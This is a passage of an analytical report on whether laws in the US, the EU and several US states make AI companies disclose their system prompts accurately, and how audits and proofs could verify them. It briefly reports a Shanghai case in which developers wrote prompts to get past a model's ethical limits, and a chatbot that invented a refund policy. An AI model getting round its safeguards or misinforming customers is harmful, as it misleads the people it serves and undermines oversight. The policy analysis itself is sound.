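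A company's statements about its prompt therefore matter legally. Anthropic describes its page as covering one version of the core prompt, so the missing tool instructions probably don't make the page deceptive. xAI promised regular updates, so a regulator would have a stronger case if the repository is out of date. Even then, the Commission would have to show that the difference mattered to consumers. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and fine the company if it later breaks that order.

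Courts have also held companies and developers responsible for their chatbots without needing a published prompt. Lin and colleagues describe two cases. A Canadian tribunal ruled against a company whose customer-service chatbot had invented a refund policy, because the company hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A court in Shanghai sentenced two developers to prison after finding that they had written system prompts to get around a model's ethical limits and produce prohibited content. The customer in the Canadian case needed only the chatbot's answer, while the Shanghai case depended on the system prompts, which investigators can demand but ordinary users can't.

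The newer state laws are mostly about catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and all frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model. Neither document has to contain a system prompt. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This ban wouldn't cover a secret instruction to favour a shop's own brand, but it could cover a false published prompt in unusual cases, such as a company claiming that its published rules on biological weapons are one of its main safeguards after it has removed them from the prompt it actually runs.

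New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't generally require them to publish prompts. Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits. From 2028, its SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the law's frontier safety rules. If a company's safety framework relied on instructions in a system prompt, the auditor would have a good reason to examine the prompt in use, but the law doesn't specifically require this.

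The European Union's code of practice comes closest to covering the text of the system prompt. Companies that sign its safety chapter send their model reports, including the system prompt, to the EU's AI Office, but the public doesn't automatically see them. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. Testing a model, however, is different from checking that the reported prompt matches the one on the company's servers. Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding. Under the Act, the European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for responding with incorrect information.

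According to Anthropic, the AI companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the White House said six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord is voluntary, and neither announcement mentions system prompts.

| Rule | Must the company publish its prompt? | Must a disclosed prompt be accurate? | Must anyone check it against the servers? |
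|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | No; it may disclose it to the agency | Yes, in what it tells the agency | No |
| US deception law | No | Yes, if the error would mislead consumers about something important to them | Only in an investigation |
| California's SB 53 | No | Only if it amounts to a claim about catastrophic risk or the company's safety framework | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No rule specific to prompts | No |
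| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No rule specific to prompts | Only if the yearly audit happens to cover it |
| EU code of practice | No; it goes to the AI Office | Yes, in what it tells the regulator | No, though the Commission can investigate |
| White House accord | No | No rule specific to prompts | Only if the auditor's task includes it |

### Penalties or proofs?

A penalty deters a company only if somebody is likely to find the violation. If a false prompt could bring a $1 million fine and the chance of discovery is one in 20, the expected fine is $50,000. A large provider could quickly gain more than that by using a cheaper model or selling more of its own products. New York's law covers developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that, and bad publicity may well cost them more.

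Fines also do little about mistakes that nobody in the company has noticed, such as Anthropic's three bugs in 2025. An automatic check on the servers is much more useful in such cases, and it doesn't depend on an employee willing to speak out. California protects some employees who report problems, but mainly catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53, so someone who reported a dishonest shopping assistant might have to rely on other laws.

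The law can do more than a proof when a statement is accurate but misleading. If the shop publishes its full prompt but hides "mention our premium range" in the program that assembles the input, a proof can still show that the committed program ran correctly. A court can consider whether the shop misled customers, and order it to produce the program, its emails and its sales targets. It can also award compensation to customers who paid too much, which a proof can't do.

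The two approaches would work better together. Lawyers could use a public log with signed entries to establish what the company claimed on a given day, and signed evidence from the server to establish what the company ran. An Illinois auditor or the EU's AI Office could ask for both without making the prompt public.

Current law also discourages publication, because a company takes on some legal risk if its published prompt is wrong and can avoid that risk entirely by publishing nothing. Higher penalties for inaccurate prompts could therefore persuade companies to stop publishing them. Lawmakers who want accurate disclosure would probably also have to require publication and give companies a short period to correct honest mistakes.
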